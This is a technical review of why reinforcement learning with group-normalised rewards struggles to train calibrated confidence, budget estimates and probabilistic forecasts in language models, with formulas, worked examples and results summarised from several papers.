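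An answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability and to the gap between its reward and the mean reward. When nearly all the probability lies on answers with the same reward, whether that reward is high or low, every answer contributes little, because the common answers earn almost exactly the mean and the others have almost no probability.

The result extends to PPO, the most common RL method at the time. The rescaling of updates in modern optimisers doesn't help much, because it applies to the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with little variation in reward still contribute little to the update compared with the others. SFT doesn't share the problem, because its loss is largest for unlikely targets.

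Razin and colleagues then checked how often this matters in practice, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, including NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and ToTTo (descriptions of tables), many prompts had a reward standard deviation near zero although the reward was far from its best. RL barely improved the reward on these prompts, while SFT did much better. The more such prompts a dataset contained, the further RL fell behind SFT.

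Razin and colleagues found that learning was extremely slow even in controlled experiments that ruled out RL's failure to sample enough answers to find good ones as the cause. They also tried a higher learning rate, a different temperature, and a reward for entropy, but none of these standard adjustments was adequate.

A short round of SFT before RL raised the reward and left far fewer prompts with a standard deviation near zero. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. This suggests that the warm start helped mainly by giving RL some differences in reward to learn from, since 1% of the prompts can hardly teach a whole task.

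This may carry over only partly to the budget runs. The earlier experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were old models even in 2023, and their tasks and RL method were different. The theorem describes the collapsed model well, because its standard deviation is zero on every probe. It explains less about how the model collapsed, since many of the untrained model's groups should still have had unequal rewards. A gradient that was working as designed pushed the model towards "impossible", and vanishing gradients explain why it stayed there.

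### Tests on newer models and on agents

Later work has found the same dependence on reward differences in current training. With rewards of 0 or 1, a group of G answers with k successes has a standard deviation of √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* equates this standard deviation with the size of the gradient before normalisation. It is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.24 when one in 16 is right, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

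Discarding unanimous groups keeps them from diluting an update, but it can't give the model the correct answers it lacks. *COPO* (2025) notes that for small models, most samples come from groups in which every answer is wrong. DAPO therefore discards much of what a small model generates, which slows training. It would discard every group from a model that answers "impossible" to everything.

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, estimate how many samples RL needs when successes are rare. They divide the number of tokens a model may write by the average number it needs to reach its first correct solution. As this ratio approaches zero, the required number of samples grows without limit. In their experiments on reasoning problems, models learned most efficiently at a ratio between 1.5 and 2.

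A larger token allowance would not have helped with the budget probes, where the answer takes only a few tokens. The theory also includes a more relevant bound, which Wachi and colleagues take from earlier work. Under this bound, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the chance that an answer scores well above the model's average. Wachi and colleagues assume noiseless rewards and problems that the starting model can at least sometimes solve, so the theory covers slow learning but not the case where a good answer never appears.

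Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, ran the test closest to the budget experiment. In *RAGEN-2*, they trained language-model agents with RL on tasks that included planning, web navigation and running code. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt, then measured how much of the gradient came from the reward and how much from the KL and entropy terms. The reward's part grew steadily with the variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms was about the same size in all six groups.

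On prompts with little variance, the KL and entropy terms therefore make up a much larger share of the update, and these terms do not depend on which answer suits which prompt. The evidence on the lowest-variance group is somewhat unclear, because Wang and colleagues describe its reward gradient as nearly vanishing in one place and as substantial but carrying almost no useful signal in another. In either case, the agent learns little about the task from the update.

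They found that agents trained this way can drift into reasoning that varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the prompt. Entropy does not detect this, because it measures only the variety within each prompt. So they tested whether one could tell which prompt in the batch had produced a given piece of reasoning. Their best such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The same check would have detected the budget collapse, because when the answer to every probe is "impossible", one cannot tell which probe an answer belongs to.

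An entropy bonus might therefore have kept the budget model's answers varied without making them depend on the probe. Wang and colleagues instead updated the agent only on the prompts whose rewards varied most, which improved performance across their tasks. This would not help a model that has already collapsed, because its rewards no longer vary on any prompt.

The filter might have helped the budget model if it had been applied from the start, though nobody appears to have tried this on this task. It ranks prompts by raw reward variance, before any normalisation, so the reward weights would matter again. The untrained model's hits earned about 0.31 on average, compared with 0.2 for a correct "impossible". At equal success rates, finishable probes would have had more than twice the variance of failed ones, so the filter would have favoured them.

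## Why a model that always sounds confident is hard to retrain by reward

The budget model's answers narrowed to "impossible" during RL, but when the task is to state a confidence, the answers are usually narrow before RL starts. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *RAGEN-2*) call a model's distribution over confidence values before RL its confidence prior. They argue that a prior concentrated almost entirely on high values is hard to correct with RL, and that a round of SFT should spread it out first.

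### Confidence before any training for it

Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answered maths questions from the DeepScaleR training set, ten times each, and wrote a probability of being right after every answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Confidence in wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as confidence in right ones.

Small models report confidence just as high on trivia. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave 95 or more on 91.7% of the questions, and two never went below 50. One of the seven was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Lin and colleagues trained to estimate budgets.

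The little variation that remained carried some information. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and the models' average confidence on a question tracked its difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli used one short prompt and a temperature of zero, and notes that other researchers saw more graded confidence in a 27-billion-parameter model. So a saturated prior is common among small models but may depend on how they are asked.

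### The size of the push on each value

Wang and colleagues' first proposition gives the gradient that acts on each confidence value. For a given question and answer, p is the chance that the answer is right. The model can write any of the confidence values c_1 to c_K after the answer. Each value c_i has a raw score, or logit, η_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities π_i.

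If the reward for a stated confidence is minus its Brier score, the expected reward for writing c_i is

u_i = −[p(1 − p) + (c_i − p)²]

and the model's average reward is J = Σ π_j u_j. Raising η_i slightly increases π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J)

The push on a value equals its probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. A value that the model almost never writes therefore gets almost no push, however high its reward would be.

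Suppose the answer has a 0.4 chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 after it 98% of the time. Let the other 2% be mostly 0.9, with an occasional 0.4:

| Confidence | Probability | Expected Brier score | Reward above average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.5425 | −0.0013 | −0.00127 |
| 0.90 | 1.9% | 0.4900 | +0.0512 | +0.00097 |
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.2400 | +0.3012 | +0.00030 |

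Writing 0.4 would cut the expected Brier score by more than half. But 0.4 gets less than a third of the push that 0.9 gets, because the model writes 0.9 nineteen times as often. If the model wrote all three values equally often, the push on 0.4 would be about 0.061, which is 200 times its current size.

At first the model mostly learns to write 0.9 instead of 0.95, which is nearly as wrong. Once 0.9 has most of the probability, the chance of writing 0.4 can fall for a while, because the logit for 0.9 is still rising faster than the logit for 0.4.

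The theoretical paper *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-action example of the same trap. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on a poor action. If the best action starts with 5% and the third action with 1%, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If those two shares are swapped, the policy first drifts towards the third action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

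Mei and Osband (2026) report in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the escape can be exponentially slow. They propose a modified gradient that accounts for both how surprising each action was and how much reward it earned, and prove that it escapes much faster in simple decision problems. Their neural-network test used images of handwritten digits, so it is unclear how much this would help a language model.

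Wang and colleagues also show that if all values other than the most common one have a combined probability of ε, the absolute gradients sum to at most 2ε times the gap between the best and worst expected rewards. In the example, that limit is 2 × 0.02 × 0.3025, or about 0.012. This result is closely related to the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues described.

The formula assumes that the logits for one answer can move independently, but a real model shares its parameters across questions, so learning on one question can improve or worsen its performance on another. The formula also leaves out group normalisation, which Wang and colleagues treat as a fixed divisor that changes the size of the update but not its direction.

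### The cost of rarely writing the right number

The second proposition puts a minimum on the Brier score of a model whose confidence values are in the wrong place. Let C be the stated confidence, Z the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and m the probability that the model writes a value less than δ away from p. Then

E[(C − Z)²] ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m)

A share 1 − m of the stated values are at least δ away from p, and each of these has an expected squared error at least δ² above the unavoidable p(1 − p).

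If δ = 0.5 in the example, 0.4 is the only value less than δ away from p, so m is 0.001 and the minimum expected score is 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.999, or about 0.49. The model's actual expected score is 0.54. A model that always wrote 0.4 would have an expected score of 0.24.

This inequality only gives the minimum loss for a misplaced prior. It holds for any model, trained or not, so it is not evidence that RL will fail. A misplaced prior affects RL through sampling. Wang and colleagues drew eight responses per question, and if each had a 0.1% chance of including a value near p, only about one in 125 groups would contain one.

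### How far RL alone got

RL from such a start was not hopeless in practice, despite these propositions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 160 steps with RLCR, the reward from Damani and colleagues. RLCR gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. They tested the model on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. They report ECE and AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100.

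On the maths sets, average ECE fell from 34.36 to 14.46 and AUROC rose from 71.90 to 82.36. Rewarding only correct answers still left ECE at 31.52, so most of the drop in ECE came from the confidence term.

The model wrote about 16 different confidence values per maths benchmark, although the three most common made up 68% of its responses. Its confidences were therefore concentrated but had not collapsed. The model had not stalled either, since RL still made its confidences considerably more accurate.

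After RLCR, the model's confidence still varied much less than its accuracy between easy and hard tests. It solved 91% of MATH-500 but only 52% of MinervaMath, a gap of 39 percentage points, while its average confidence differed by only about 10 points. On MinervaMath, AUROC barely changed, from 60.84 to 61.57.

In runs with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE on the training questions fell from about 25 to between 8 and 14, but AUROC also fell, from 71–74 to 64–68. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that RL corrects the model's average confidence without teaching it to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they do not explain why AUROC rose on the maths benchmarks for all three methods. One possible reason is that these runs trained only on questions for which the eight sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. This excludes the questions a model always or never gets right,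 which are the easiest to separate by confidence.

### Writing low confidences into the model first

SFT can raise the probability of a value even if the model hardly ever writes it. If the target in the earlier example is 0.4, the SFT gradient on its logit is 1 minus its probability, or 0.999, compared with 0.0003 under RL. The two losses have different scales, so the ratio of these gradients is not a ratio of learning speeds.

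*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) explains the difference by writing SFT as a form of RL in which only an exact match with the target earns a reward, and each match is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigns to the target. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that this weight cancels out on average because the model would sample the target only a fraction π of the time, so SFT does not make enormous updates for very rare targets.

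Wang and colleagues call their warm start CalibSFT. They first had Qwen3-8B answer each of 36,915 training questions 50 times, which produced about 1.8 million responses, and checked every answer. Then they replaced the confidence in each response with a target:

target = 0.5 × (the question's success rate) + 0.5 × (1 if this response is right, 0 if wrong)

If the model got a question right 20 times out of 50, its success rate is 0.4. The right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target over all 50 is still 0.4. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best to state 0.4, its actual success rate. If it can tell them apart, it can learn from the 0.5 difference between the two targets.

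The model is always right or always wrong on many questions, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on them would have replaced one narrow prior with another. Wang and colleagues grouped the responses by target, to two decimal places, and drew 349 from each of the 100 groups. Wrong answers always have targets below 0.5 and right answers above it, so half of the 34,900 examples were wrong answers.

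That creates a risk of teaching the model bad reasoning. So in the SFT stage, they trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer only when the answer was right, but to reproduce the confidence in every case. They also gave the confidence and the reasoning equal weight in the loss, because a confidence is only a few tokens long and would otherwise count for very little beside a long solution.

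The equal weighting mattered more than leaving out the wrong reasoning. Ordinary SFT on everything gave an ECE of 27.65 on the maths sets. Weighting the two parts equally lowered it to 16.87, and leaving out the wrong reasoning then lowered it to 14.23. Accuracy was about 58.5% in all three cases, so imitating wrong solutions did little visible harm to accuracy here.

After SFT, the model was not well calibrated on every dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was right 95% of the time, but its ECE rose from 3.35 to 30.61, as one would expect from training on as many wrong answers as right ones. RLCR then lowered ECE to 2.81, so here RL corrected miscalibration that the warm start had caused.

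### Five RL methods from two starting points

Wang and colleagues ran five RL methods with and without CalibSFT. Apart from RLCR, DCPO scores the answer and the confidence separately, CoCA and C3RL are other ways of training both together, and ReDoubt trains confidence only after a round of RL for correct answers. The table gives averages for RL alone and for RL after the warm start:

| RL method | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
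|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.46 → 8.59 | 82.36 → 86.32 | 31.17 → 18.20 | 69.38 → 71.31 |
| ReDoubt | 16.94 → 14.28 | 81.05 → 86.99 | 23.98 → 18.89 | 69.88 → 73.93 |
| CoCA | 19.95 → 18.51 | 80.66 → 85.63 | 24.12 → 18.89 | 66.79 → 71.22 |
| DCPO | 12.16 → 10.39 | 78.21 → 85.08 | 32.41 → 17.31 | 68.13 → 72.75 |
| C3RL | 28.06 → 14.35 | 68.36 → 79.70 | 48.00 → 17.38 | 62.19 → 63.03 |
| No RL | 34.36 → 14.23 | 71.90 → 79.93 | 46.94 → 25.49 | 65.71 → 61.20 |

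The warm start improved every average for all five RL methods. On maths, SFT alone (last row) had an ECE of 14.23, practically the same as RLCR without a warm start, but RLCR had the higher AUROC. On the other questions, SFT alone lowered AUROC to 61.20, below the untrained model's 65.71, and RL raised it again. For RLCR, using both gave better results than either alone, so the improvement did not come from SFT alone.

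The warm start lowered ECE in 61 of the 80 pairs of RL method and test set, and the gains were largest where RL alone had left the model very overconfident. Most results come from single runs, but Wang and colleagues repeated RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds and found differences much larger than the variation between seeds.

Better confidence estimates also let the model answer more questions within a fixed error limit. The model declined to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold, set so that, with high probability, at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. On maths, the RLCR model could answer 31.4% of questions without the warm start and 62.6% with it. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 82.0%.

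It is harder to tell which property of the warm start made RL work better. Wang and colleagues credit the spread of confidence values. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the effective number of values on maths was 49, compared with 7 after RLCR alone (they use the exponential of the entropy, a slightly different formula from Fan and colleagues'). But CalibSFT changed the accuracy of the confidences as well as their spread, and two other results suggest that spread isn't the only property that matters.

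The model trained with SFT but without balanced sampling put 76% of its confidences at the extremes of 0 and 1, yet it had a slightly better AUROC and Brier score than the balanced version. The paper reports no RL run from this model, which would have been the most direct test of whether a narrow prior is harmful in itself. In another version, the model could write only "low", "medium" or "high". Three words leave little room for spread, but the warm start still raised AUROC on maths after RLCR, from 73.56 to 79.58. Using many different numbers may matter less than having some probability on low confidence and using it for the answers that should be doubted.

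The comparison also gives the warm-started models more computing time. Collecting the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours and the SFT stage about 9, while 200 steps of RLCR took 127. Developers can reuse the responses for other RL methods, but for a single training run, the same total computing time would have allowed more than twice as many RL steps. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a longer run without the warm start would have caught up.

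### A longer run in which confidence did not move

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a longer run in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, though with another model and other questions. They tried several GRPO configurations on Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions, a reward like RLCR's and 32 responses per question. None of the configurations changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81.

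ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 during the run, but in each stretch of about 43 steps it equalled the gap between average confidence and accuracy, apart from rounding. It fell when the model happened to get more questions right and rose when it got fewer right. AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.75, so the confidences were not all identical, and the run was a stall rather than a collapse in the terms used for the budget runs.

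Xi and colleagues say that their runs were lightly tuned and show only that calibration was not easy to achieve in their setting. High initial confidence can't be the whole reason, since Wang and colleagues' RL runs also started with it and made clear progress. The small incentive to calibrate may have contributed. In Xi and colleagues' runs, confidence was about 0.16 above accuracy, so lowering every confidence by that amount would improve the average Brier score by only 0.16², or about 0.026, whereas getting one more answer right is worth about 1. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gap started at about 0.25, so closing it would improve the score by about 0.06.

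SFT did move the confidence of the same model. Xi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether an answer would be right from the model's activations just before it wrote the answer. (They call the classifier a probe, but the word means something different in the budget experiment.) On TriviaQA, the classifier's ECE was 0.015, while the model's written confidence had an ECE of 0.178. The activations therefore contained much better information about whether the answer would be right than the model's written confidence did.

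The SFT targets came from the classifier. The model answered each training question 20 times, and the classifier scored every response. A program then replaced the confidence stated in each response, including any figure in the reasoning, with that score. Another model checked that the wording still fit, so that a solution described as definitely right did not end with a confidence of 35. Fine-tuning started from the same model as the failed RL runs. Training on 10,000 of these responses lowered ECE from 0.178 to 0.031 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.135 on three other sets of factual questions.

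The new labels were responsible for this. When Xi and colleagues trained on the responses with the original confidences left in place, ECE on TriviaQA was still 0.159. Using the question's success rate as the label, which is half of CalibSFT's target, gave an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.024 for the classifier's score in otherwise identical training (both runs started from the base model, which did slightly better). They suggest that the classifier's scores are easier to learn because they come from information already in the model, whereas some differences in success rate seem arbitrary given that information. Neither kind of label helps when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In a multiple-choice test, confidence from every source stayed high on such questions.

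This comparison of SFT and RL is uneven. The SFT method used the model's activations and a classifier trained on 10,000 questions with known answers, while the RL runs had only the reward and little tuning. Xi and colleagues also ran no RL after SFT, so their result shows that SFT can replace RL for this purpose, but not that starting with SFT would have fixed the stalled RL run.

### Training the probability instead of the written number

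The trouble in all these RL runs begins with the model having to write a number before the reward can act on it. Fan and colleagues remove that step. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads the confidence from the relative probability the model gives them at a fixed place after the answer:

c = π(H) / (π(H) + π(L))

RL still trains the answers, but an ordinary regression loss, (c − t)², trains the confidence c. The target t combines the response's result with the success rate of its group, much as in CalibSFT. The gradient on the difference between the two tokens' logits is 2(c − t)c(1 − c). If c is 0.95 and t is 0.4, the gradient is about 0.052, even if the model has never written 0.4.

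The factor c(1 − c) still slows learning when c is near 0 or 1, but at c = 0.95 it is about a fifth of its maximum, so the slowdown is mild compared with the one in the earlier table. In Fan and colleagues' tests on maths and code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared, and its confidences covered the full range from 0 to 1. The drawback is that users have to read the confidence from token probabilities, because the model no longer writes it as text.

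## How noisy outcomes distort the training signal

When a model states its confidence in an answer, each response in a GRPO group has its own answer, which can be right or wrong independently of the others. But if 16 responses each give a probability that a bill will pass, the same parliamentary vote determines all 16 scores. Budget estimates also share a single outcome. An agent that starts twice from the same Sokoban position might use 900 more tokens the first time and 1,300 the second. The recording contains only one attempt, so the reward compares all 16 intervals with a number that partly reflects luck.

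Only more events can average this luck away. A larger group of answers can't, because every answer in the group is scored against the same outcome. On any single event, the right forecast scores worse than one that is somewhat too high if the event happens, or somewhat too low if it doesn't.

### Two forecasts of one event

In this illustration, which does not come from any of the papers, an event has a true probability of 0.7. Half of the answers in a group are 0.7, the other half are 0.9, and the reward is minus the Brier score.

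| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 without normalisation | Advantage of 0.9 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| It doesn't | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

The overconfident answer gains a little in seven cases out of ten and loses four times as much in the other three. Without group normalisation, the losses outweigh the gains, and the expected advantage of answering 0.9 is correctly negative, at −0.02. Normalisation divides by 0.04 when the event happens and by 0.16 when it doesn't, so a gain and a loss count equally. The expected advantage then depends only on how often each occurs, and it becomes +0.4. These figures hold for any group size, as long as the answers split evenly.

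The same arithmetic applies to any two forecasts. The higher one scores better whenever the event happens, so its expected normalised advantage is 2p − 1, where p is the true probability. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected advantage of +0.4 when paired with 0.5, which is correct, but 0.99 has the same expected advantage when paired with 0.9, even though 0.9 is closer to p.

There are two separate problems, noise and bias. Noise affects training even without normalisation. Seven events in ten push the model towards 0.9, and the advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than four times the size of its expected value. It takes about 84 such events before the average advantage is two standard errors below zero. Normalisation adds bias, so more events reduce the noise but only make the push towards 0.9 more reliable.

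### Sharing the draw is not the fault

Scoring all answers against the same outcome helps in one respect. If the answers 0.7 and 0.9 were scored against independent draws of the event, the difference between their rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.41. With a shared draw it is 0.18, because good or bad luck affects both. Independent draws do better only in larger groups. With eight answers of each kind, they reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the two average rewards to about 0.14, while a shared draw leaves it at 0.18.

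For this reason, Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gave every attempt in a group the same schedule of random failures. The experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model to use office tools that sometimes failed, and compared shared schedules with separate ones. With shared schedules, final success under tool failures was 5.1 percentage points higher on average and higher for each of the three random seeds, but the experiment missed the learning-curve criterion that Sakib had registered in advance. When the noise came from a grader that wrongly failed some correct attempts, sharing it made almost no difference to learning.

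Sakib also proves that sharing the randomness leaves the expected gradient unchanged if GRPO only subtracts the mean, but the proof doesn't extend to GRPO with normalisation. Reducing the noise in reward comparisons also doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient. In a two-action example, sharing lowered the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient.

*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) uses a model with two actions to show how normalisation can fail with a shared draw. One action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The first action has the higher average reward, but the second beats it 80% of the time. With a shared draw, the normalised update depends only on the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so it favours the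 second action.

Gupta calculated the expected push towards the gamble for a policy that starts by choosing each action half the time:

| Group size | Normalised, separate draws | Normalised, shared draw | Mean subtracted only, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.150 | −0.013 |
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 32 | −0.060 | +0.295 | −0.024 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

A large enough group corrects the direction of the update when the draws are separate, but a larger group strengthens the push in the wrong direction when the draw is shared. In the shared case, the variance of the update also settles at 0.16 instead of falling towards zero. These results are exact sums for a very simple policy, so they show the mechanism but not how much it harms a language model in training.

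The same mechanism may have affected the budget runs. Suppose that attempts succeed 40% of the time from positions that look alike to the model. Half the answers in a group are "impossible", and the other half are intervals that earn 0.9 whenever the attempt succeeds. Under the reward that Lin and colleagues used, the intervals earn 0.36 on average and "impossible" earns 0.12. Subtracting the mean gives the intervals an expected advantage of +0.12. Normalisation cancels the reward weights and changes this advantage to −0.2, because "impossible" earns the higher reward more often. So if normalisation was on, uncertainty about success may have further pushed the model towards "impossible", even when its intervals were good enough to be worth giving.

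### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a task with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true rate of "yes" between 0 and 1, and drew each answer at random using its category's rate. They used a table of adjustable parameters in place of a language model to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category. The reward was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the actual answer.

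GRPO trained the model to answer 0.01 in every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 in every category above it. The model gave calibrated answers when trained with any of the other three methods: GRPO without normalisation, PPO, or RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group.

The second task used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and results from CRISPR experiments, in which biologists lower the activity of one gene at a time and measure how cells change. The model had to give the probability, from 1% to 99%, that a particular gene would strongly affect a particular cell trait. The test used genes absent from the training set.

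| Method | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The ECE of 0.292 is close to the 0.32 that a model with 67% accuracy would get by forecasting 1% or 99% every time. Accuracy hardly differs between the methods because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the poor calibration.

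The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary GRPO. Its reward on the validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested it at the same late point as the other methods to see where its performance would end up. Stopping earlier would presumably have given a better score.

All the CRISPR runs started from Qwen3-4B with no SFT on the task. An answer in the wrong format received the lowest possible reward, and after training, each model produced at most one invalid answer in 5,608. Three of the four methods learned calibrated forecasts from single outcomes without a warm start, and the fourth failed because of a division in its update rule.

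### Why the bias feeds on itself

Bereket and Leskovec explain the result with an approximate formula for the expected advantage of a forecast q under GRPO:

E[A(q)] ≈ p · (r(q,1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (r(q,0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

Here r(q,1) is the reward for q if the event happens and r(q,0) the reward if it doesn't. The μs are the average rewards in the group for each outcome, and the σs are the standard deviations. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, dividing by them would change only the size of the update. They are roughly equal when the policy spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1. But as the forecasts concentrate above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence shrinks relative to the gain. That makes the forecasts even more confident, which widens the difference between σ₀ and σ₁.

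Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a different team from the one behind *DeltaTTG*, extended this analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. They show that for large groups, normalised GRPO acts as if the true probability of outcome k were proportional to

p(k) / (σ_k + ε)

For the group in the earlier example, the σs are 0.04 and 0.16, so the two weights are 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875. The event's effective probability in the update is therefore 0.90 instead of 0.70. Once the answers have moved up to an even split between 0.9 and 0.99, the same formula gives an effective probability of 0.98.

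The distortion doesn't always cause overconfidence. If the group were split between 0.1 and 0.3, the formula would give 0.37, which is too low. Ye and colleagues prove only that normalisation changes the target unless all the σs are equal, and that it sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller σs. Their proof also assumes that all answers in a group use the same evidence, which isn't true when each agent runs its own searches.

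### Other scores, and an agent that searches

Bereket and Leskovec used the log-likelihood in all their training runs. In an appendix, they also calculated advantages for the Brier score and found the same exaggerated advantage for overconfident forecasts, but they reported no training run with that score. They suggest that other proper scoring rules would behave the same way but leave the proof to others. The two-forecast example gives some support to this, since any score that favours the higher forecast when the event happens, and the lower one when it doesn't, leads to the same +1 and −1.

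Ye and colleagues later supplied the missing training runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive, read articles and forecast questions from the betting site Polymarket. They ran it with the Brier score and with the log score as the reward, each with and without normalisation. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2:

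| Reward | Brier score with normalisation | Without | Invalid forecasts with normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

About half of the difference in the first row comes from invalid forecasts, which each get the worst score of 2. Invalid forecasts don't contribute to the difference in the second row, where the normalised run finished worse than the untrained model (0.731) and slightly worse than giving every option the same probability (0.771). When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs, the harm from normalisation remained significant under both rewards, but the share of questions on which the model favoured the right outcome did not change significantly. The harm grew as training went on.

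### Learning from single outcomes

Removing the division does not remove the noise. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for getting close to the true answer. Another replaced the true answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem whose answer was 60 had a 60% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. A third rewarded only the format.

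The model solved about 75% of problems after training on true answers and 67.5% after training on format alone. With coin-flip labels, it averaged about 65% over several seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The coin-flip labels seem to have been no better than no labels, and possibly worse.

In an earlier experiment, Levy trained models on real questions with known outcomes, and they consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this collapse to a constant answer to the noise in the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some set-ups, encourage a model to repeat the base rate. If about half the events happen, 50% is the best constant answer.

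However, Levy acknowledges in an October 2026 note that these runs used group normalisation and that this weakens the outcome-based results. In the maths experiment, the bias from normalisation would be expected to do harm by itself. When the true answer is 60, the label is 100 more often than 0, so a normalised update favours higher numbers even after the model has reached 60. The constant 50% is harder to explain this way, because the bias normally pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

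Other teams have trained forecasters on single outcomes without such a collapse. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 questions, nine-tenths of them synthetic. Its best system averaged the forecasts of seven models trained with ReMax, an RL method without group normalisation, and some safeguards to keep training stable. The system reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also trained on outcomes alone, and subtracted the group mean from each reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Noisy outcomes therefore slow training but don't prevent it, provided that the updates are right on average and there are enough separate events.

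### Replacing the outcome with a rate

A developer can also reduce the noise in the label itself. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) did this for American football in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. At each play, the model estimates the probability that the team with the ball will win. Betting markets publish odds during games, which provides a useful standard of comparison.

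Training on the final result failed partly because of noise. A game's result is a single random sample, and training on it pulls the model towards whatever happened. Using many plays from the same game doesn't make up for this. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024) notes, about ordinary statistical models, that all the plays in a game share the same result. A hundred plays from one game therefore provide much less evidence than one play from each of a hundred games.

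The second reason was that training made the arguments the model wrote before forecasting incoherent. Singh and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, but noise probably makes it worse. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a team wins against the odds, the update reinforces any bad argument that led to a high forecast for that team.

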